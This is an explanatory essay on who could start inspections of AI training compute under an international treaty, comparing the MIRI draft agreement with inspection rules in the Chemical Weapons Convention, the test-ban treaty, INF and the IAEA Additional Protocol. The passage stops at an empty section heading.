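# Who should trigger inspections of AI training compute under an international treaty

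## What inspectors would check, and the ways an inspection can start

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. Some researchers want a treaty that caps it. The largest training runs have produced the most capable models, and such runs need thousands of specialised chips, which are easier to count than ideas or software. A state that accepts a cap will want to know that its rivals keep to it too, so the treaty needs inspections, and somebody must have the right to start them. Who holds that right largely determines who can force an inspection of a suspicious building and who can prevent one. Other states could hold it and ask for an inspection when they suspect a breach. The supervisory body, the international organisation that checks compliance, could hold it and send inspectors on its own initiative. Or the suspected state could invite inspectors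 in to clear its name.

No such treaty is in force, but *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a full draft, with articles, numerical limits and commentary. The draft is strict because it comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that expects superintelligence built with present methods to end in catastrophe. Readers who find MIRI too pessimistic can still use it to see what inspectors would look for.

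### A limit on training compute

A modern AI model is a very long list of numbers, called parameters. To train it, computers run data through the model, measure how wrong the output is, adjust the parameters to reduce the error, and repeat this an enormous number of times. A training run is one continuous effort to train a model on a set of chips. Each adjustment takes multiplications and additions, which engineers count as floating-point operations, or FLOP. The count is a total, so it doesn't depend on speed. A thousand chips working for one day do the same amount of training as one chip working for a thousand days.

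The MIRI draft bans any training run above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP need approval and monitoring, and runs below 10^22 FLOP are unrestricted. Many models that already exist when the agreement starts are freely available for download and cannot be recalled, so the draft also bans further training of any existing model above 10^23 FLOP. The draft counts either the operations actually performed or their equivalent in a standard 16-bit format, whichever is higher, so developers cannot lower the count by using a less precise number format.

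The draft measures computing power against Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip that performs 990 trillion operations per second in the 16-bit format. Scher and colleagues assume that a developer roughly doubles this speed by using 8-bit arithmetic but keeps the chips busy only half the time, so the two effects roughly cancel out. Sixteen H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would then perform some 1.6 × 10^16 useful operations per second. They would reach the monitoring line in 7.3 days and the ban in two years. On the same assumptions, a thousand chips would reach the ban in about twelve days, and ten thousand in about 28 hours.

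Developers have already trained models with more compute than the ban would allow. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, three times the limit. MIRI's *Summary* cites an estimate that by 2025 developers had trained about 30 models with more than 10^25 FLOP, starting with GPT-4.

Scher and colleagues say they would prefer to limit models' capabilities rather than the number of operations used in training, but nobody can confidently predict a model's capabilities before training it, whereas anyone can estimate the operations in advance. A fixed limit on operations becomes looser as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given level of capability by a factor of three each year. If that trend held for two years, a run one-ninth the size would produce an equally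 capable model.

The draft addresses this by restricting research into more efficient training and by letting the head of its technical body change the limits at once when delay would be a security risk. Such a change lapses after thirty days unless the governing council approves it. Neither measure is certain to work. If algorithms keep improving anyway, inspectors will have to look for smaller and smaller clusters of chips.

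### Watching declared sites and finding hidden ones

Inspectors under such a treaty would have two different jobs. One is to watch declared sites, the data centres that a state has reported to the supervisory body. Under the MIRI draft, every linked group of chips more powerful than sixteen H100s must be kept at a declared site. States get 120 days to gather these chips and register them by location, type and quantity, with serial numbers where they have them. They must update the register at least every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any AI chips.

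After that, the draft provides for continuous on-site checks and leaves the choice of methods to the technical body. Inspectors may work in the building alongside tamper-proof cameras and meters for power, heat and network traffic. Operators may have to declare what their chips are computing, and inspectors can have some of that work rerun to check the declaration. If these methods cannot give enough assurance, the operator must switch the chips off, and inspectors must confirm that they stay off.

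The state must report any run between the two limits in advance and provide all the code, access to the training data and an estimate of the FLOP. American and Chinese inspectors on site must then approve the run in writing, and either side can refuse.

This regime is heavy because inspectors have to be on site until chips can be monitored reliably from a distance. Scher and colleagues think that chip owners could probably get around remote monitoring on 2025 hardware. Drawing on earlier research, they expect chips that foreign inspectors could trust remotely to take another two to five years to develop, plus time to build or retrofit them.

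The question of who may start an inspection hardly comes up at a site like this, because the state consented when it joined the treaty and the inspectors are already inside. Disputes could still arise over sensitive facilities, such as military and intelligence data centres, where the draft allows more automated checks and fewer foreign visitors. A rival state might doubt the instrument readings there and want to send inspectors.

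The other job is to find what a state has left out. The state may run an undeclared site, a building full of chips that appears on no register, or file a false declaration, for instance by registering a data centre but omitting one of its halls. Cameras don't help with undeclared sites, because inspectors can install them only in buildings they know about.

Scher and colleagues say it is a significant challenge to give states justified confidence that none of them has a secret project on undeclared chips. Their scheme relies on each state's own police and regulators to find chips within its borders while international inspectors observe, so a government that wanted a secret project could sabotage its own search. They think intelligence services can probably find a data centre with 10,000 H100s. They are unsure about a cluster of 1,000, which, by the arithmetic above, could be used to break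 the ban in under two weeks.

The register does make this job easier in one respect, because the draft forbids large clusters outside declared sites. If inspectors enter a hidden building and find more than sixteen linked H100s that no state has declared, they have found a breach, whatever the chips were computing. Without that rule, they would have to prove that someone had carried out an illegal training run, perhaps weeks earlier, on machines the owner had since wiped.

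Before inspectors can check anything, they have to get into the building. The treaty must provide a way for evidence such as a satellite image, a purchase record or a tip from an engineer to lead to an inspection. The choice of who can trigger an inspection matters far more for this than for monitoring declared sites.

### Six ways to start an inspection

A requested inspection starts when one state suspects another of a breach and asks for an inspection. For example, China might learn of a warehouse in Nevada with an unusually large power line and ask for an inspection. Arms controllers often call a short-notice inspection of a suspected site a "challenge inspection". Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, only a state may request one, but some draft AI treaties also let a council of states start one.

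The supervisory body starts an own-initiative inspection without a request from any state. For example, if its analysts noticed that a country had imported several thousand more chips than its register shows, the body would send a team.

In an invited inspection, a state asks inspectors to visit its own territory, usually to clear itself of suspicion. If newspapers reported a secret cluster beneath a ministry, the government could deny the story and ask inspectors to check.

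Inspections can also begin without any suspicion. A routine inspection is a scheduled or randomly chosen visit to a declared site: the supervisory body might visit every declared data centre twice a year and draw a few more by lot. A quota inspection is a visit that one state may make to another a fixed number of times a year without giving a reason. The United States might have the right to walk into any five Chinese data centres a year, and China into any five American ones. (The MIRI draft also puts a yearly ceiling on challenge inspections in any one country. That is no quota in this sense, since each of them still needs credible information and approval.)

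The last way is an automatic trigger, a measurement threshold agreed in advance that starts an inspection when it is crossed, without a political decision. The MIRI draft contains no such trigger, but it suggests a plausible example. With the algorithms of 2025, chips that train a model exchange far more data with one another than chips that run a finished one. A treaty could therefore require an inspection when traffic between the chips in a data centre declared for running models stays above an agreed level for two days. An automatic trigger needs an instrument in the right place, and a hidden site has none inside, so only something measurable from outside, such as heat or power draw, could set it off there.

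A treaty can use several of these triggers at once. Under the MIRI draft, a state's request or analysis by the technical body's own staff can start a challenge inspection, and the same council must approve it in either case.

### Raising a suspicion, deciding, inspecting, judging

The phrase "the right to trigger an inspection" can be misleading, because it covers several powers and a treaty can give each one to a different party.

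The first is the power to bring evidence of a suspected violation to the supervisory body and have it considered. The MIRI draft gives this power to many parties, though none of them can order an inspection. Any member state can request a challenge inspection, the technical body's analysts can flag a problem, and whistleblowers get protected channels for reporting hidden chips or false declarations.

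A council of states usually decides whether to send inspectors, and the outcome can depend heavily on its voting rule. Under an authorising vote, an inspection goes ahead only if enough members vote for it, while under a blocking vote it goes ahead unless enough members vote against it. If a council of ten acts by simple majority and splits five to five, the inspection goes ahead only under the blocking vote. The MIRI draft requires an authorising vote by consensus, the most demanding form, in a council whose only initial members are the United States and China.

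Then someone has to choose the inspectors, get them into the site and settle what they may look at. States usually insist on managed access, which means negotiated limits on what inspectors may see, so that inspectors can check a site without learning unrelated secrets. They might count the chips in a hall, for example, but not read the data on them. A government that has failed to prevent an inspection can still dispute which parts of the site inspectors may enter.

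Finally, after inspectors report what they found, somebody must judge whether it amounts to a breach. In the MIRI draft, an accused state has five days to answer an inquiry, and the council can act as arbitrator. If the council confirms a violation, it can demand extra monitoring, make the state give up hardware, or call for sanctions.

Member states can also judge evidence for themselves, not just the council. As MIRI explains, the draft lets them act on credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence, with measures ranging from trade restrictions to, in the extreme case, a targeted military strike. The council would then review those measures. Because states may use force based on their own evidence, they need a peaceful way to check it, which an inspection provides. If nobody can start one, governments must either act on suspicion or do nothing.

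### Where matters stand in late 2026

Governments are a long way from adopting such a system. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for their agreement does not exist. In September 2026, Trump and several technology companies signed a White House accord on AI, which the Associated Press reported as a promise by the firms to "self-police". The accord is voluntary and gives no state the right to inspect another.

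The United States and China have at least begun to talk, holding their first AI dialogue in September (Roytburg 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). Vice-Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent chaired it and agreed on a special channel for major AI incidents, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場* on the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網. The White House announced that what it calls the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November (Berkowitz 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*), and 聯合新聞網 later gave 27 November as the date for the next round.

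Officials and commentators did not name inspections among the topics they expected at the US-China AI talks. In a speech on 10 November, covered by The Straits Times in *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent expected the two sides to compare methods for testing models before release, discuss how to keep human judgment in command, and have a direct line for serious incidents. The Chinese commentary account 玉渊谭天, in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, expected talks on how to grade AI risks, rules for reporting incidents, and a wider framework with room for more countries. Its list included what should happen when a side fails to report, which is about as close as the public agenda came to compliance.

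Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen alongside the Asia-Pacific summit of 18 and 19 November. Trump announced afterwards that they would set up "joint guardrails" on AI, but gave no details of what these would contain or when negotiations would begin, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). Bessent added that the two leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* noted that this understanding appeared in no written statement. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* pointed out that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Trump has meanwhile declared his opposition to "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

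Outside observers expected little more. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution called an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future" in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. The experts in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* thought a mechanism for reporting incidents was possible. One of them, the consultant Paul Triolo, said that even for this, both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, and then agree on how serious an incident must be before one government tells the other.

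The path that MIRI sketches towards its agreement includes an incident channel. Its second stage introduces secure lines between officials and advance notice of large training runs. Joint tests of verification methods come only in the next stage, alongside negotiations on limits that each side can check. The step between these stages is considerable, because the state where something went wrong decides what the other side hears through an incident channel, whereas inspectors would try to find out what that state had left unsaid.

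## The case for inspections requested by other states

The Chemical Weapons Convention and the nuclear test-ban treaty both leave it to member states to request an inspection when they suspect a breach. A treaty on training compute could do the same, mainly because governments usually know more than anyone else about what other governments are hiding. The United States and China have informants, and they also have satellites and signals interception, which arms controllers call "national technical means". An international secretariat has its members' declarations and readings from its own instruments, and neither helps much with an undeclared building.

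Even organisations with their own inspectors depend on this kind of help. Scher and colleagues point out that member states gave satellite images and documents about Iran's undeclared enrichment to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries don't turn civilian nuclear material into weapons. Intelligence also prompted the agency to demand a special inspection in North Korea. These cases don't prove that states must request inspections themselves, since the agency acted on evidence from others. But a state that makes the request itself keeps more control over when to act and how much to reveal. Under the test-ban treaty, it can also withdraw the request if the answers satisfy it.

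Governments are also in danger if a rival cheats. If China secretly trained a model far above the limit, the United States would face the military and economic consequences, so American officials have strong reason to pursue even weak evidence. The staff of a supervisory body have to keep working with all of its members and could easily find reasons to wait for better evidence. The weakness in this argument is that governments have other interests besides the treaty. A government that suspects a breach may keep quiet because it is in trade talks or because the suspect is an ally. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention have been very slow to use their right to request inspections.

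A request for an inspection is also an accusation, and one advantage of having states make it is that they can be held accountable. After a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a council of member states reviews whether the requesting state abused its right and, if so, considers whether that state should bear some of the cost. The test-ban treaty, in the text published by the CTBTO, the organisation preparing to run it, goes further by allowing its council to suspend an abuser's right to request inspections or to sit on the council. A secretariat would probably be hard to penalise in the same way, since its money comes from the member states.

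A government will also find it easier to let foreign inspectors into a military data centre if it can send inspectors into its rival's. The treaty booklet from CTBTO (2023) has a clause that gives all members an equal right of verification and an equal obligation to accept it, whatever their technical and financial capabilities.

### A request under the Chemical Weapons Convention

The Convention, in force since 1997, has a Technical Secretariat with inspectors, led by a Director-General. An Executive Council of member states oversees their work. Article IX, reproduced in *Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding* on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, starts with gentler steps than an inspection.

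A state that has doubts about another should, whenever possible, ask it about them first. The other state then has ten days to send information that answers the doubt and explain how it does so. The worried state can instead ask through the Executive Council, which has 24 hours to pass the question on and another 24 to pass back the answer, so one round can take twelve days. If the answer is inadequate, the state can have the council ask again, and the council may call on the Director-General to set up a group of experts to examine all the available information. If the state is still unsatisfied, it can request a special session of the council. If the doubt remains unresolved after sixty days, it can request a special session of the whole membership.

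A state can skip these steps and immediately request a challenge inspection of "any facility or location" on another member's territory, including undeclared places. That makes this procedure a better guide for finding hidden chips than the rules for routine visits.

The state sends its request to the Executive Council and the Director-General at the same time. The annex that governs these inspections, the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, requires the state to name the country it suspects, the point where inspectors will enter that country, the size and type of the site, and the observer it wants to send. The state must also identify the provisions that the other state may be breaking, describe the nature and circumstances of the possible breach, and supply "all appropriate information" behind the suspicion. The annex doesn't restrict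 the kind of information, so a satellite photograph, a shipping record or a defector's account could presumably count.

The Director-General acknowledges the request within an hour, checks that it is complete, and helps the state fill any gaps. The Director-General does not judge at this point whether the suspicion is justified. The Secretariat starts preparing the inspection, and the council has a short time to stop it.

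The requesting state can leave the exact location of the site out of its request, as long as it gives the location to the Director-General in time for the Director-General to notify the suspected state at least twelve hours before the inspectors arrive in the country. It should then provide a diagram of the site and its coordinates, to the nearest second if possible, which is about thirty metres on the ground. The suspected state may not know which building to clear out until it is notified.

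### A request under the test-ban treaty

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty forbids all nuclear explosions. *Enforcing the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* (Chalmers and Wingo, 2024) explains that the treaty has never entered into force because 44 named states must all ratify it first. No state has therefore been able to request an inspection under it, although the treaty sets out the full procedure for doing so.

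It resembles the chemical weapons procedure, with shorter deadlines. A member has 48 hours to answer another member's question, and seeking clarification through the Executive Council takes at most four days. Here too, a state can skip clarification and request an inspection immediately.

The rules on evidence are quite different. A nuclear explosion shakes the ground and can release radioactive particles and gases. The treaty has a worldwide network of sensors to detect these signs, and all members get the raw and processed data. A request for an inspection must be based on these data, on "relevant technical information" from a state's national technical means, or on both. A defector's word alone does not seem to be enough.

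*Article IV*, a commentary on the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) website that gives the American reading of the treaty, summarises what else a request must contain. The requesting state must give the approximate place and time of the suspected explosion and its probable environment, such as underground or at sea. It must name the state or states it wants inspected and propose the boundaries of the search area, which, as FAS notes elsewhere, may cover up to 1,000 square kilometres. It must also provide all the data behind the request and the results of any clarification.

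Negotiators argued over whether a state could use its own intelligence to support a request for an inspection. According to FAS, some states wanted to exclude such intelligence because they expected countries with better satellites to use them in a discriminatory way. The United States insisted on including it and succeeded. States would raise the same complaint about an AI treaty, probably more strongly, because a training run produces no shock wave for a shared network of sensors to record. A state without a good intelligence service would have an equal right to request an inspection but little evidence to support its request.

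The test-ban procedure also gives the suspected state more warning. Within six hours of receiving a request, the Director-General passes it to that state and then asks for an explanation, which is due within 72 hours. Some traces of an explosion fade quickly, but the underground cavity remains. A government could move a thousand chips by lorry in much less than 72 hours. A compute treaty would do better to follow the Chemical Weapons Convention and let the requesting state withhold the site's location at first.

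Neither treaty allows the secretariat to request an inspection. In the test-ban treaty, this fits a wider division of labour. Chalmers and Wingo, of the London research organisation VERTIC, explain that the secretariat supplies data and states draw their own conclusions about compliance. FAS reads the treaty as giving the secretariat no power even to recommend a conclusion about whether a member has kept its basic obligations. Requesting an inspection comes close to recommending one, since the requester has to claim grounds for suspicion.

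The Technical Secretariat of the Chemical Weapons Convention checks compliance from day to day and must tell the Executive Council about any doubts, but only a state can request a challenge inspection. Governments therefore decide whether to take the most hostile step in the procedure, and they can weigh it against the rest of their relations with the suspected state.

### The two routes in the MIRI drafts

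Scher and colleagues based the challenge inspections in Article X, paragraph 3, on the Chemical Weapons Convention. A state's request can start the process, but they added a second route through analysis by the technical body's Information Consolidation division, which receives declarations, tips and intelligence. In both cases, the council considers the information and then asks for more, proposes an inspection or drops the matter.

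MIRI has published another version of this clause in *Article X*, on the website for the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. That version has the same two routes, but the council approves an inspection by majority instead of by consensus.

The draft has a gap in the second route. Both the inspected state and the state that requested the inspection must approve the inspectors, but Article X has no rule for who approves them in the requester's place when no state has made a request.

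Scher and colleagues expect the key intelligence to come from states. They argue that giving the technical body its own intelligence service, one good enough to reassure members, would be unprecedented. They also think it unnecessary, because any state that regards superintelligence as a grave threat will already be watching potential developers. The division therefore has to keep the secrets it receives safe, and convince intelligence services that sharing a finding puts their methods at little risk and that the risk is worth taking.

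The draft also puts the United States and China in a better position to spot a breach than the technical body. The technical body must give both countries everything it receives or produces, unfiltered, and each country also runs its own verification effort. An American analyst could therefore compare the international register of chips with a classified satellite image that the technical body might never see.

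Other members have no such guarantee. A smaller state that wanted an inspection would depend on its own findings, what its allies chose to share, or a whistleblower. The draft makes help from a whistleblower more likely, because whistleblowers may take their evidence straight to a member state, and members are to offer them and their families asylum or humanitarian protection. Even a country without satellites might therefore get evidence from someone who had worked in a hidden data center.

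Article X requires "credible information" for a challenge inspection, but doesn't define the term or list what a request must contain. A working treaty would have to be more precise. The test-ban rule would be a poor choice, because it would probably exclude a whistleblower's statement, which may be the best available evidence of a hidden data centre. The list in the Chemical Weapons Convention would need few changes. The requesting state would describe the site, name the suspected breach (for example, more than sixteen linked H100s that appear on no register), and give its reasons for suspecting it.

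Article XI sets out the milder steps. A state with a concern notifies the suspected state, the council, and the head of the technical body. The suspected state must acknowledge this within 36 hours and provide clarification within five days. If that doesn't settle the matter, the first state can turn to the council, which can share what it knows, have the technical body compile more documents, or hold closed technical sessions. The state can also request a challenge inspection at this stage, but Article X does not require it to wait for clarification first.

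Scher and colleagues halved the ten days that the Chemical Weapons Convention allows because digital developments can spread so fast, and they think even five days may be too long. The speed of training runs supports their concern. A thousand H100s could reach the training compute limit in the draft in about the time it takes to put one round of questions through the Convention's council. With ten thousand, a suspected state could finish the run before it had to acknowledge the question.

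Asking for clarification also warns the suspect. That does little harm if the doubt is about a declared site, such as a data centre whose register entry doesn't match the customs records. But a state with good evidence of a hidden cluster would do better to request an inspection straight away.

### The problem of accusing a rival in public

The main objection to requested inspections is that each request is a public accusation. If the United States asked for an inspection of a building in China, it would be announcing that it suspected China of cheating. If the inspectors found nothing, the United States would look foolish or malicious, and China might well answer with a request of its own. A government that foresees this may decide not to request an inspection when its suspicion is only moderately strong.

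Secret evidence makes the decision harder. Chalmers and Wingo note that a state may be unable or unwilling to share evidence if doing so would reveal how it got it. If the state does share it, other states may not understand or trust it. So a government can be fairly sure of a breach and still have no case it can present to a council.

Chalmers and Wingo conclude from disputes under the chemical and biological weapons conventions that building confidence behind the scenes is easier than resolving concerns in public. They think even formal clarification creates "a very public stage" that states could misuse. The problem is presumably worse with a demand to send in inspectors, which is more hostile than a request for clarification.

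Quota inspections avoid most of these problems. Visits take place every year anyway, so another one doesn't imply an accusation. The visiting state can also choose a site without giving a reason, so it doesn't have to reveal any intelligence.

The best-known example is the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, under which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up a class of land-based missiles. According to FAS, each side could make 20 short-notice inspections a year for the first three years, 15 a year for the next five, and 10 a year for the five after that, or 185 in total over thirteen years. The host didn't know which site the inspectors wanted to see until the inspectors declared it. The inspectors then had 24 hours to check which missiles, equipment and facilities were there. Closed sites were open to inspection as well as active ones, and only former missile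 production plants were exempt, so nearly every site the treaty covered could be inspected at any time.

START, the 1991 treaty that cut long-range nuclear weapons, also used yearly quotas. Under the US State Department's *Inspection Protocol* for START, each side sent the other a list of proposed inspectors, and the other side could object to any of them.

Quotas are simplest with two parties. After the Soviet Union broke up, Belarus, Kazakhstan, Russia and Ukraine all held inspection rights in the United States under START, and had to agree among themselves how each would take part. In an AI treaty with a hundred members, a quota for each pair of states would expose the United States and China to inspections by every other member. The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, which limited tanks and other heavy weapons, addressed this problem with passive quotas. These set how many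 inspections a state must accept in a year and, according to FAS, applied to declared sites.

### Why quotas suit known sites

The INF quotas covered declared sites as well. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation notes that the short-notice visits went to specific sites designated in the treaty, after baseline inspections in 1988 had established how many missiles each side had and where. Later inspectors could check what they saw against that record. A compute treaty could use a register of data centres in the same way, with inspectors counting the chips in a hall and comparing the total with the register entry.

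A quota also works as a deterrent when the list of declared sites is fairly short. Suppose a country has 100 declared data centres and a rival may choose 20 at random to visit each year. Each site has a one-in-five chance of a visit in any year, and close to an even chance over three years. A government would be taking a serious risk by training an illegal model at one of them.

Hidden sites are not on the list. Negotiators could extend the quota to every building in the country, but random visits would then achieve very little. If the country had 5,000 warehouses and factories large enough to hold a secret cluster, 20 visits a year would give each a 1 in 250 chance of being inspected. The rival would need 1,000 visits a year to restore the one-in-five chance.

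A rival with good intelligence could use one of its 20 visits on a warehouse it suspected, rather than choosing at random, and never have to explain why. That would avoid the problem of secret evidence. But it would be hard to get states to agree to this, because they would be giving a rival 20 searches a year of any military base, ministry or company laboratory it was curious about, with no need to show a connection to chips. The Chemical Weapons Convention does allow challenge inspections at any location, but the requesting state must explain its suspicion, and its request can be reviewed for abuse.

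Under the full MIRI draft, quotas would add little at most declared sites, because inspectors would already be there. They would be more useful in a treaty with lighter monitoring, or at the military and intelligence data centres where the draft relies more on automated checks.

Quota visits could also help indirectly with hidden sites. Suppose inspectors on a quota visit count 8,000 chips in a data centre that should hold 9,000, and the operator can't account for the rest. The visiting state now has evidence that a thousand chips are somewhere else, and it can cite that evidence in a request for a challenge inspection without mentioning its satellites or informants.

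## The case for inspections started by the supervisory body

A government that asks for an inspection is accusing another government of cheating, and it may keep quiet for reasons that have little to do with the evidence. If the supervisory body can send inspectors itself, no government has to make the accusation. The body can also act on weaker evidence, because it can ask for access on the ground that it doesn't know enough, which is much milder than telling a government it has broken a treaty.

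If grid records showed a warehouse in Texas drawing far more electricity than warehouses normally use, China would be unlikely to start a public dispute over it. An international inspectorate could ask the American government for an explanation and visit the site if the answer was inadequate, much as a tax office can query an unusual return without accusing anyone of fraud.

The body can also combine reports when no single government has all of them. Japan might know about a shipment of chips to a warehouse, China might know about a new power line there, and an engineer might have written to the body in confidence. Suppose the odds that the warehouse hides a cluster start at 1 to 50, and each report is three times as likely to appear if the cluster exists as if it doesn't. One report raises the odds to 3 to 50, a probability of about 6%. All three raise them to 27 to 50, or about 35%, which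 is clearly enough to justify a visit. This calculation assumes that the reports are independent. If three governments passed on the same informant's story, the body's analysts would have to notice and count it as one report.

Governments also watch their rivals more closely than their friends. The United States is unlikely to ask for an inspection in Britain, whereas an inspectorate can apply the same rules to everyone. The IAEA does this in its routine work. Its *INFCIRC/153 (Corrected)*, the model for its standard safeguards agreement, caps routine inspections by formula. Each reactor, for example, adds one-sixth of a person-year to a country's yearly maximum. The criteria for deciding how much to inspect below that cap include the form of the nuclear material and the quality of the state's own accounting, but not the country's alliances. A compute treaty could base the number of visits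 to a data hall on the number of chips in it.

Frequent visits also make an extra one less likely to attract public attention. The IAEA carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities, according to Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* That is an average of roughly eight a day.

### Special inspections

States without nuclear weapons that join the Non-Proliferation Treaty must let the IAEA check all their nuclear material. Under the standard agreement, inspectors on a routine visit may look at the records but may go only to "strategic points" that the agency and the state agreed in advance. They normally give a week's notice, or 24 hours at the most sensitive plants. The agency may also carry out some routine inspections without notice, choosing them by random sampling.

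The agreement also gives the agency a stronger power, to make a special inspection if it considers that the information from the state, including the state's explanations and the results of routine inspections, is "not adequate for the Agency to fulfil its responsibilities". Inspectors can then make extra visits or ask to see additional places and documents. The agency doesn't have to allege a breach or wait for another government to complain.

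The agency decides when to ask for an inspection, but it must first consult the state about it, and it gets access to additional places "in agreement with the State". If they disagree, the agreement's procedures for settling disputes apply, and a separate provision covers cases where action is "essential and urgent".

The name "special inspection" also causes trouble. The agreement separates these inspections from routine ones, so a government asked to accept one will probably take the request as a sign of suspicion, however politely the agency words it. The visit then loses much of the advantage of looking ordinary.

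### What inspectors missed in Iraq

Iraq broke its standard safeguards agreement with the IAEA. It did some of its secret work in buildings next to the ones IAEA inspectors visited, at the same facilities, according to *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* (Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and colleagues, 2010), a history written largely at two American national laboratories. After the 1991 Gulf War, IAEA teams working with a United Nations special commission uncovered an extensive weapons programme. The Congressional Research Service (2017), which advises the US Congress, reports that the agency's annual inspections of declared facilities had missed almost all of it.

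Rosenthal and colleagues think the agency could have done its job better, but they put most of the blame on the agreement, which essentially confined inspectors to certain points in declared facilities and gave the agency little information about nuclear work elsewhere in Iraq. The agency always had the right to start a special inspection, but it presumably had no reason to inspect buildings it knew nothing about.

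A compute treaty could easily repeat this mistake. If inspectors may enter only the halls that a state has listed, the state can put its illegal chips in an unlisted hall next door. If the supervisory body learns nothing about imports, power lines or construction outside declared sites, it will seldom have grounds to start an inspection.

The Iraqi case doesn't prove that an inspectorate with wider powers would have found the programme. The teams that uncovered it worked in a country that had just lost a war, with the support of a United Nations commission. No supervisory body could count on such conditions in the United States or China.

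The reform took six years. The IAEA quickly made the changes its existing powers allowed, including a new rule in 1992 on when and how states must report the design of their facilities. Anything more needed the members' consent. The agency spent years on legal studies, field trials and consultations before producing a draft in 1996. A committee of governments negotiated it from July 1996 to April 1997, and the agency's Board of Governors approved the result, the Model Additional Protocol, in May 1997.

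Six years would be far too long for a limit on training compute. If algorithms kept improving threefold each year, a model that needed 10^24 FLOP would need only about 1.4 × 10^21 six years later, well below the level at which the MIRI draft requires any monitoring. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023), a study of what AI treaties could learn from nuclear ones, recommends building an incomplete verification system early, with legal powers and precedents that let governments close the gaps quickly once they have the political will.

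### Complementary access

The Additional Protocol is an agreement that a state signs in addition to its safeguards agreement. According to the IAEA, its main aim is to let the agency give assurance about possible undeclared activities as well as declared ones. The state must declare far more, covering all of its nuclear fuel cycle from raw material to waste. It must also let inspectors into more places, which the agency calls complementary access.

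According to the Congressional Research Service's *States' Obligations Under Additional Protocols to IAEA Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements*, the agency may ask for access to "assure the absence of undeclared nuclear material and activities" or to resolve a question about whether a declaration is correct and complete, depending on the type of site. As with special inspections, neither reason amounts to an accusation. The agency must give at least 24 hours' notice before inspecting an undeclared location. At declared facilities, two hours can be enough, or less in exceptional circumstances.

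Rosenthal and colleagues consider the Protocol especially strong at declared facilities, because inspectors can go anywhere on the site, including into every building. This would make it much riskier to hide work next door to inspected buildings, as Iraq did. Elsewhere in the country, the agency can seek access to fuel-cycle activities, or to any other location, whenever it has a question or finds an inconsistency in what it has been told. The agency also combines declarations with public information and reports from member states to judge a country's programme as a whole, which lets an inspectorate make use of scattered reports.

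The Protocol also bars the agency from "mechanistically or systematically" checking everything in a state's expanded declaration, according to *A Retrospective of INFCIRCs 153 and 540*, on the training site of PNNL, an American national laboratory. The agency instead visits some places "on a selective basis". This spares states a stream of visits. It also has the advantage that a government receiving a request can't always tell whether the agency suspects something or has merely picked that site this time.

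In a compute treaty, complementary access might start with mismatched records. Suppose exporters report sending 9,000 AI chips to a company that has registered only 8,000 at its data centre. The supervisory body asks where the rest are, and the company says they are in storage. Inspectors already at the data centre could check the building next door on two hours' notice. Visiting a storage depot across the country would require a day's notice. Inspectors could check the company's answer without any government having accused another of building a secret cluster.

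To start inspections itself, the supervisory body needs a steady supply of declarations and reports to compare. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, suggests that countries could require domestic data centres to report their usage, while an International AI Agency harmonises and monitors the national rules. The agency would learn little from these reports about a data centre that its owner had also hidden from the national regulator. It could still find gaps at declared sites, such as chips that are no longer accounted for.

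Nuclear inspectors can also use environmental sampling outside nuclear facilities, which means collecting dust, soil or water and testing it for traces of nuclear work. The Board approved this method when it approved the Protocol. Training a model leaves no comparable residue, so compute inspectors would have to find the chips themselves or records of their use.

### The compromises behind the Protocol

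Governments made compromises to reach this agreement, some of which would ruin a compute treaty. The IAEA had proposed that states report both imports and exports of nuclear equipment, and that it check them. The final text requires states to report only exports, with no systematic checks. Its equipment lists also leave out dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. AI chips are dual-use, so a compute treaty with the same exemption would leave out the chips it needed to count.

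Adoption of the Protocol is also voluntary. By October 2017, 148 countries had signed it, but Rosenthal and colleagues found that in March 2009 the countries with more than one nuclear facility that had not adopted it included Iran, Brazil and Egypt. A government with something to hide is more likely than others to stay out of an optional agreement. A compute treaty would do better to put the supervisory body's right of access in the main text, so that no state could join without accepting it.

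Perhaps the biggest difficulty is that the best precedent for inspections started by a supervisory body comes mainly from countries without nuclear weapons. Rosenthal and colleagues say that governments could not have approved the Protocol unless the five recognised nuclear-weapon states had been willing to accept parts of it. The United States accepted all the measures, while China and Russia accepted only those that concerned their dealings with states without nuclear weapons. In a compute treaty, the most important sites to inspect would be in the United States and China, and neither is used to being inspected in this way.

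### Who inspects under existing treaties

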